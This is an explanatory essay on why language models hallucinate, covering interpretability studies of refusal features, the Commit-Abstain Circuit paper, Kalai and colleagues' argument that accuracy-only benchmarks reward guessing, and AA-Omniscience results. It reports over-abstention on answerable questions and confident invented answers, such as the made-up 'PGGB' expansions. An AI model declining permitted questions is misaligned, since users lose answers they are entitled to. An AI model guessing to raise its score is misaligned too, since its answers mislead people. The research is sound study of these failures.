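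Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the Karpathy error a misfire and says misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Haiku probably did know something about Karpathy, though, since the title it gave was from his field. The features respond to how familiar the person is, but answering the question requires one particular fact. If this mismatch caused the error, we should expect many errors on obscure facts about fairly well-known people. The false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may have the same cause, though they came from other models.

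This is good evidence that such a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not that it explains most of Haiku's hallucinations. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and they failed to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. They take both as signs that they had found only part of the mechanism.

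### A signal the base model already has

Haiku's base version isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it already separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) could check this in Google's Gemma 2 because its base and chat versions are both open. They took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the base model for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

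They then used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal state as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. For each direction they calculated a separation score,

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}},$$

where each f is the share of names of that kind on which the direction is active. A direction that was active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the direction whose lowest score was highest, so that it had to work for all four. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this direction was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Another direction, chosen in the same way for known names, was active on the real versions.

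Both directions came from the base model, but they also affected the chat model. Adding the unknown-name direction to the chat model's internal state made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. These additions were about twice as large as the model's normal internal state, so they are a rather extreme test. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights is a milder test, and it greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

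Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning used a signal that pretraining had already produced. If fine-tuning had built a new detector of unfamiliar names, the base model's direction would have no obvious reason to affect refusals. An existing signal would also help explain why the models that Gekhman, Kang and their colleagues trained could decline questions they had never seen in training. Training on examples of "I don't know" would only have to connect that signal to a new reply. Attaching that reply to random questions, as Kang and colleagues did with one model, would not make the connection.

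However, the unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, fetch facts from the position of a name. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced how strongly these heads attended to the name. The chat model may therefore decline because it failed to retrieve a fact, rather than because fine-tuning connected the direction to declining. Either way, the chat model relies on something it learned in pretraining, but only comparing the connections before and after fine-tuning could show what fine-tuning changed.

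The signal also had little effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and adding either direction changed its answer only slightly.

### The margin between answering and declining

A question can contain a familiar name and still have no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten instruction-tuned models respond to unanswerable questions. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them answerable. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions, such as those about unsolved problems, have no definitive answer. In SQuAD 2.0, the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue,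 the model must combine facts from several documents, one of which is missing.

Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues identified 17 tokens that usually begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The margin is the difference between the highest scores in the two groups:

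$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}.$$

A positive margin means the model's most likely first token begins an answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the margin separates the two kinds of question. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A coin toss would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The average over all models and benchmarks was 0.811, so the margin is quite informative about whether a question is answerable. Yet 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin.

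These two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the margins, not on whether they are above or below zero. Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 6, 5 and 4, and three unanswerable ones have margins of 3, 2 and −1. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the model answers the two unanswerable questions with margins above zero. A cut-off of 3.5 instead of zero would remove both errors.

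The real models would not gain nearly as much from a higher cut-off, because they also declined too often. Averaged across the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, 29% of the answerable questions had a negative margin. Over-abstention was slightly more common than unsupported answers in their data, but the balance depended on the benchmark. On SQuAD 2.0, the models leaned towards answering 39% of the unanswerable questions and declining 22% of the answerable ones. On MuSiQue, these figures were 10% and 42%.

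### Early commitment and late correction

Each layer of these networks contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block that processes each token's information separately. Every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates its final token scores. If we hold the last rescaling step fixed, the margin is therefore a sum,

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k,$$

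where v_k is the contribution of component k and κ collects a few remaining terms. A positive v_k pushes towards answering and a negative one towards declining.

For example, Nguyen and colleagues asked the 3-billion-parameter Llama model whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels this question unanswerable, but the model answered yes, with a margin of 7.94. The MLP in layer 19 alone contributed 8.27 to that margin. Later MLPs in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73, too little to reverse the decision.

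To find out which components mattered generally, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training in two separate runs, one with constant pressure to open every gate and the other with constant pressure to close every gate. If a component makes little difference to the task, its gate opens or closes with the pressure. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together these components form the "Commit-Abstain Circuit", which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components.

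The margin tended to rise in favour of answering over the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. On those questions, it then fell sharply below zero. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to make the model decline. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model commits to answering early and that the correction comes late and is often too weak.

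They support this by counting components. At 70% of the depth, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in all ten models, although by less than two to one in six of them. But the names are misleading, because the gates sort components by whether they help separate answerable from unanswerable questions. For example, a component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones does what a detector of unanswerable questions should do, so training keeps its gate open and it counts as commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues give the reverse example of a component that contributes 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, which counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering on both.

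This may explain a result they call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, the models answered more questions. On average, 31.7% of questions switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. Strengthening the components had the effects their names suggest. When they multiplied the outputs of the commitment-promoting components by up to 3, the models declined 21% of answerable questions, down from 32%, and answered 42% of unanswerable ones, up from 30%. Strengthening the abstention-promoting components had roughly the opposite effect. The growth of the margin through the layers is better evidence for early commitment than the component counts, because it doesn't depend on the names.

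### A classifier that reads the circuit

Adding up the contributions loses information about which components produced them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the separate contributions whether a question was answerable, and to decline if the predicted probability was too low. On held-out questions, this raised decision accuracy, the share of questions rightly answered or rightly declined, from 69.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 12.2 points. The rate of false abstentions, where the model declined an answerable question, fell from 0.320 to 0.127. Even a simple weighted sum of the contributions raised decision accuracy by 10.6 points.

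Most of the improvement came from declining less. The accuracy and recall that Nguyen and colleagues report imply these averages for the ten models:

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |
| Average | 30% → 25% | 32% → 13% |

The classifier greatly reduced both kinds of error on KUQ, perhaps because questions about unsolved problems are often recognizable from their wording. On MuSiQue, it more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered. Even if every answer to an answerable question were correct, the classifier would score worse on MuSiQue than the original margin for any error penalty above about 2.

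The classifier also beat the sign of the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two benchmarks that were not used in its training. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit barely beat the sign of the margin on the original benchmarks. That comparison favours the circuit, though, because Nguyen and colleagues had selected their candidate components for contributions that differed between answerable and unanswerable questions.

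### Unanswerable questions and missing knowledge

Some of the errors counted in these experiments may not be hallucinations. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, a passage about a Scottish election said that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to parliament. The question was whose key figures did return. A 3-billion-parameter Ministral model answered that Labour's key figures did not return, which agrees with the passage and partly corrects the false premise. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, but AbstentionBench counts pointing out a false premise as abstaining.

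Their study also can't establish whether assistant training caused the early commitment, because it includes no base models. The build-up towards an answer might come from pretraining, with the late correction added by fine-tuning, or both might already be present in the base models. Measuring the margin in successive checkpoints of one model, such as Tulu 3 or Olmo 3, would help decide between these possibilities.

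The early build-up and Haiku's default of declining could both operate in the same model, although they seem to conflict. Lindsey and colleagues followed the effects of individual features on a few questions about names, while Nguyen and colleagues added up contributions to the first token on questions that often included a passage. Familiar people and places in a passage might suppress a default of declining even when the passage lacks the answer, though neither team tested this.

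Nguyen and colleagues also leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of those errors in the chat version of Gemma 2B, a small model from the generation before Gemma 2. Using only questions the model had answered, they compared its internal state just before right and wrong answers. One direction in that state, which is also active on text such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation", separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, so some information about the coming error was present before the model answered. A rule that declined whenever this direction was strongly active would still miss many errors and reject many correct answers.

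## Two models on one test, and why accuracy scores reward guessing

When developers judge a model by the share of questions it answers correctly, the model gains nothing by declining to answer, even if it has some information about which of its answers will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still guess after assistant training. They compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Another language model, GPT-4.1, marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

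The test used two versions of the prompt. One contained only the question, and the other added that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Asks for a best guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
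| Asks for a best guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the question alone, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate, but it also gives 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Under an error penalty of L, the two models score the same when

$$20.6 - 76.8L = 16.0 - 20.8L,$$

so L is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. For o4-mini to be the better choice, a false answer would have to do less than about a twelfth as much harm as a true answer does good.

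With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8. Both would do better to decline every question and score zero. GPT-5-mini is right on only 43% of the questions it answers, so it still answers too often for anyone who wants it to answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

In OpenAI's earlier figures, which Kalai and colleagues gave in their 2025 summary for the company, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The exact values differ between runs, but in both cases the model with far more errors has the higher accuracy.

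The results with the longer prompt suggest that o4-mini's lead didn't come from knowing more. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate by a statistically significant 1.6 points. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 61.7 more than before and got 5.8 more right. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the extra questions right. So GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and its accuracy in the ordinary test understated its knowledge.

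### Why a right-or-wrong test never favours declining

Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the model's beliefs. The model may not know which answer the grader will accept, but the grader must accept at least one. If there are K possible answers, their chances of being right add up to at least 1, so the likeliest of them has a chance of at least 1/K:

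$$\max_r \Pr(r \text{ is right}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K} \;>\; 0.$$

Giving that answer therefore earns at least 1/K of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. The proof doesn't require the model's beliefs to be accurate. It also covers models that search the web, because guessing still scores higher whenever a search fails to settle the question.

There are 365 possible birthdays, so a model that guesses on 10,000 questions about unknown birthdays would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong. It would still rank above a model that declined to answer any of them if the test scored only accuracy.

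The proof shows that guessing has an advantage, but not how large it is. In the birthday example, it is 0.27 percentage points, which would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. On SimpleQA, guessing raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points because the model partly knew some of the answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, even a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average. So the pressure to guess is strongest on tests where guesses often succeed.

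### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed four leaderboards that were influential in mid-2025. Two of them, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing tests. The others, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test. Together they use ten tests:

| Test | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
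|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | An answer equivalent to the known solution | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Text that follows the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes its tests | None |
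| WildBench | A high mark from a language model on a 10-point scale | Partial |

WildBench, which uses real conversations with users, is only a weak exception. Under its marking instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some flaws, which may include hallucinations, scores 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

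Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this isn't a substitute for counting false answers. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

The figure of nine out of ten somewhat overstates the problem. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and a model rarely has reason to answer those with "I don't know". The full HELM collection also contains tests that reward declining to answer. In a question from one of them, BBQ, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

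Still, developers do use the tests in the table to present their models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. But Kalai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that tests of hallucination "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". SimpleQA records wrong and declined answers separately, yet developers often quote only its accuracy figure, contrary to its designers' intentions.

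This is why Kalai and colleagues don't think another hallucination test would help much. A developer who made a model more cautious might score higher on that test but lower on most others. The researchers would rather change the scoring of the tests developers already use.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Changing the scoring means choosing a penalty for wrong answers, and the right penalty depends on the question. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three made up an answer, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". That does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that order, so the rules don't determine how large it should be.

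Without an agreed penalty for wrong answers, no imperfect model can be best for every purpose. A model that answers whenever it is at least 50% confident suits a penalty of 1, but it makes too many errors for a penalty of 9 and declines too many questions for a penalty of zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves it unstated. For a threshold of 75%, an open rubric might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 3. Equivalently, it could give 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and nothing for a mistake. The researchers used the second version in their main experiment because they found its incentives easier to understand. A small comparison suggested that models did about as well with the penalty version.

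Under open rubrics, one model can be the best at every penalty level by guessing when mistakes carry no penalty and declining more often as the penalty rises. Developers also wouldn't need to agree on how harmful an error really is, since even an arbitrary penalty gives every model the same clear task.

### A check that lowers accuracy

For their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the choice of rubric would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran the queries in February 2026. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5.)

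The remedy is a consistency check, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. If they agree, it gives the first one. If they don't, it answers "I don't know". This can catch guesses because a model guessing at an unknown date will often give a different date the second time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

These are average scores per question, without the check and then with it. Accuracy is the score at a penalty of zero.

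| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Score at L = 1, closed | Score at L = 1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

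Under a closed rubric, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject it. The score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate. Per 100 questions, the check removed 10 of Gemini's right answers and cut its wrong ones from 28 to 9. It removed 7 of GPT-5's right answers and cut its wrong ones from 44 to 14. Based on these rounded figures, the check improves the score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.2 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for Gemini.

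Under an open rubric, the check raised every score in the table, including accuracy. Accuracy rose because the check worked differently at a penalty of zero. Declining has no benefit there, so the model picked the better of the two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from choosing between two attempts, and a check that declined would still have lowered its accuracy. The open rubric signals when the system should switch from one procedure to the other.

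Claude's results resemble GPT-5-mini's. With a closed rubric, it declined to answer about a third of the questions, and its accuracy was 12 points below GPT-5's. When the prompt asked both models to guess, the gap shrank to 4 points. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend to rank the four models, but the result is another case where ordinary accuracy understates how many questions a cautious model can answer correctly.

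Stating a higher penalty made the models decline more often in all cases but one, though still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better to decline every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right when the stated threshold was 75% (a penalty of 3), and fewer than 90% when it was 90% (a penalty of 9). Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The scores can't rule out the other possible fault, that a model's confidence is accurate but it doesn't apply the stated rule.

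### From test scores to training decisions

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy that removes two or more errors for each right answer it loses. It does not show that any company trained a model to guess for this reason. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize such scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, and three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, but the paper describes no case of a developer rejecting a more cautious model because of its lower accuracy. In their summary for OpenAI, they also write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

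Their main example counts against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Anthropic has also reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. Accuracy scores may slow the adoption of cautious models, but they evidently don't prevent it.

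Training rewards cause guessing more directly than leaderboards do. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said on the company's podcast that reinforcement learning rewards right answers, which reinforces a model's inability to say "I don't know", and that benchmarks put further pressure on companies. Training rewards and leaderboards both score answers as right or wrong, but a training reward changes the model, as the falling refusal rates in the experiments by Shi and colleagues showed. A leaderboard affects a model only through developers' decisions, so new scoring there would reduce guessing only if developers then changed their training or added a check.

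A direct test would be to take many versions of a model from one training run, select one by accuracy and another by a score that penalises wrong answers, and compare how often each declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues didn't do this.

### Users, costs and other objections

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that commercial incentives matter more than benchmarks. It predicts that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Its evidence is an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with ones that looked confident, even when the confident readings were inaccurate.

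This is a serious rival explanation of why assistants guess, and it fits the finding that raters preferred plain statements to hedged ones. The prediction is weaker. The article calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis of training data, but the similar figure in that analysis, 20% of birthdays appearing only once, is an illustration and doesn't measure ordinary queries. The inconvenience to users also depends on the threshold. A general chatbot could use a low one and withhold only its wildest guesses. Even the article says the remedy makes economic sense in medicine, finance and supply chains, where errors are expensive.

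The article also argues that a model has to evaluate several possible answers to estimate its confidence, which multiplies the cost of computing. The consistency check more than doubles the work because it needs two answers and a comparison. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56. Each checked answer cost between about 0.7 cents for Claude and 4.4 cents for Grok, calculated by excluding grading and dividing by the number of questions and the five prompts used for each. That is a real expense for a service with millions of queries a day.

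But a model can decline without such a check. Stating the penalty alone raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22, with a single answer to each question. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions without any added check. The objection therefore applies more to remedies that add a check than to declining in general.

Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, raised the opposite worry, that a model which says "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. An open rubric with no penalty guards against this, because such a model would score zero. But at penalties of 3 and 9, the same model would have beaten all four unaided frontier models, so a leaderboard that used only those penalties could rank a useless model first. Soule also expects some hallucinations to remain whatever the benchmarks measure, and wants separate tools that check a model's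 statements against evidence.

Russ Abbott raises a more basic objection in a Substack post, *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*. He argues that language models learn to produce fluent text, not to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones, so penalising confident errors is inconsistent with how they learn. That describes pretraining well, but later stages have other objectives. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to decline about two in five test questions just by changing the answers in its fine-tuning data. New scoring also wouldn't require a new pretraining objective. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining might have undesirable effects, because researchers don't fully understand why the current objective works so well.

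According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the idea that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing was already familiar, and only the claim that changing both could solve the problem is new. Kalai and colleagues describe error penalties as a classic approach. Their additions are to state the penalty in the question and to do so in mainstream tests.

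They also point out the main weakness of open rubrics, which is that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model could learn to decline only when a prompt mentions a penalty, and so do well on every open-rubric test while still inventing answers in ordinary use. Closed-rubric tests, scored according to the likely harm of each error, could measure whether a model adjusts to that harm without being told the penalty. But someone would have to decide how much more to penalise a wrong dose than a wrong birthday.

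## AA-Omniscience, and what models do when wrong answers cost points

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 because scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to guess. The company argued that models should never make up factual information, whereas in coding an attempt that might fail can still be useful. The test's results for successive models show how often they decline to answer when errors lose points.

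### Questions and scoring

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

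The model has no web search or other tools. The prompt tells it to give only the answer, and says that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the reply. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

A reply that admits ignorance and then guesses also counts as not attempted. In an example from the grading instructions, a model is asked who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy and replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the reply neither gains nor loses points.

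If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the Omniscience Index is

$$\text{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

This is an error penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. But the prompt doesn't state the penalty. A model that declined whenever its confidence was below 90% would follow the instructions but miss out on points by being too cautious. The test is therefore less explicit about scoring than the open rubrics Kalai and colleagues propose.

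A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. Even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

The low scores may partly reflect how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions. They tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make the set hard enough. Suppose a calibrated model is 70% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. If the designers drop 40 of those 70 as too easy, the model gets only 30 of the remaining 60 right, so it looks overconfident. The differences between models' scores are therefore more informative than how far each score is from zero.

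### What the hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, gives the same definition.

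The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, the model failed to get 43 right, and it gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37. It declined or partially answered the other 6, so it declined at most 6% of all questions. Artificial Analysis gave the model an index of 20, which matches 57 correct answers minus 37 wrong ones.

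A high hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it should answer them all, and it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its index is 20, the best it can do, but its hallucination rate is 100%. GPT-5.5 had the same index and a similar split between right and wrong answers. Real models are surer of some answers than others, so GPT-5.5 could probably have raised its index by declining its least certain ones, but the hallucination rate doesn't show this.

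A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates in the first results, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22 of every 100 questions.

### Do more accurate models decline more?

The table converts the published accuracy figures, indexes and hallucination rates into shares of all questions. Version 1.1 of the benchmark, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

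| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | about 90% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
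| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

More accurate models aren't reliably more willing to decline to answer. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model when OpenAI released it, but it declined far less often than Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.7 and about 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about two-thirds of a point. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

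A model's caution can change a lot between releases while its accuracy stays about the same. In figures that Artificial Analysis published in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1 fewer right answer per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, but 18 fewer wrong ones, so its score was 17 points higher. Google may have changed many things between the two releases, but the gain can't have come from more right answers.

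Anthropic's models moved in the other direction. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. Its accuracy must have risen enough to outweigh the extra guessing.

Claude Fable 5.1 also answered more often than Fable 5. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the index stayed level. If a wrong answer lost more points than a right answer gained, Fable 5 would score higher.

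The contrast is sharpest in version 1.1. As of the start of November 2026, Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index. Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1 but 17 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. When Carbon gave an answer that was clearly right or wrong, it was right about 93% of the time. Without a consistency check, all four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA scored below zero at the same penalty. The comparison is loose because the questions and prompts differ, but it suggests that at least one current model can decline often enough to score above zero under a heavy penalty.

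Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the three models with the highest index. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48, and the third-place model scored 46. Argon therefore answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered roughly half or more.

Newer models have since moved up the accuracy ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy in version 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A high accuracy ranking doesn't mean that a model declines to answer when it should, as Fable 5.1 and Carbon illustrate.

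### Declining as part of a general score

Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream tests to give credit for declining to answer, and one widely used ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, now does. The index combines nine tests of general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of it. Of those 15 percentage points, 10 come from accuracy and 5 from 1 minus the hallucination rate. Developers have a reason to care about their scores on the index. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google included Carbon's score among the results it presented at the launch.

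However, adding the two measures creates a different incentive from deducting a fixed penalty. A model that declines every question earns all 5 points for avoiding hallucination, as many as a model earns by getting half the questions right and half wrong.

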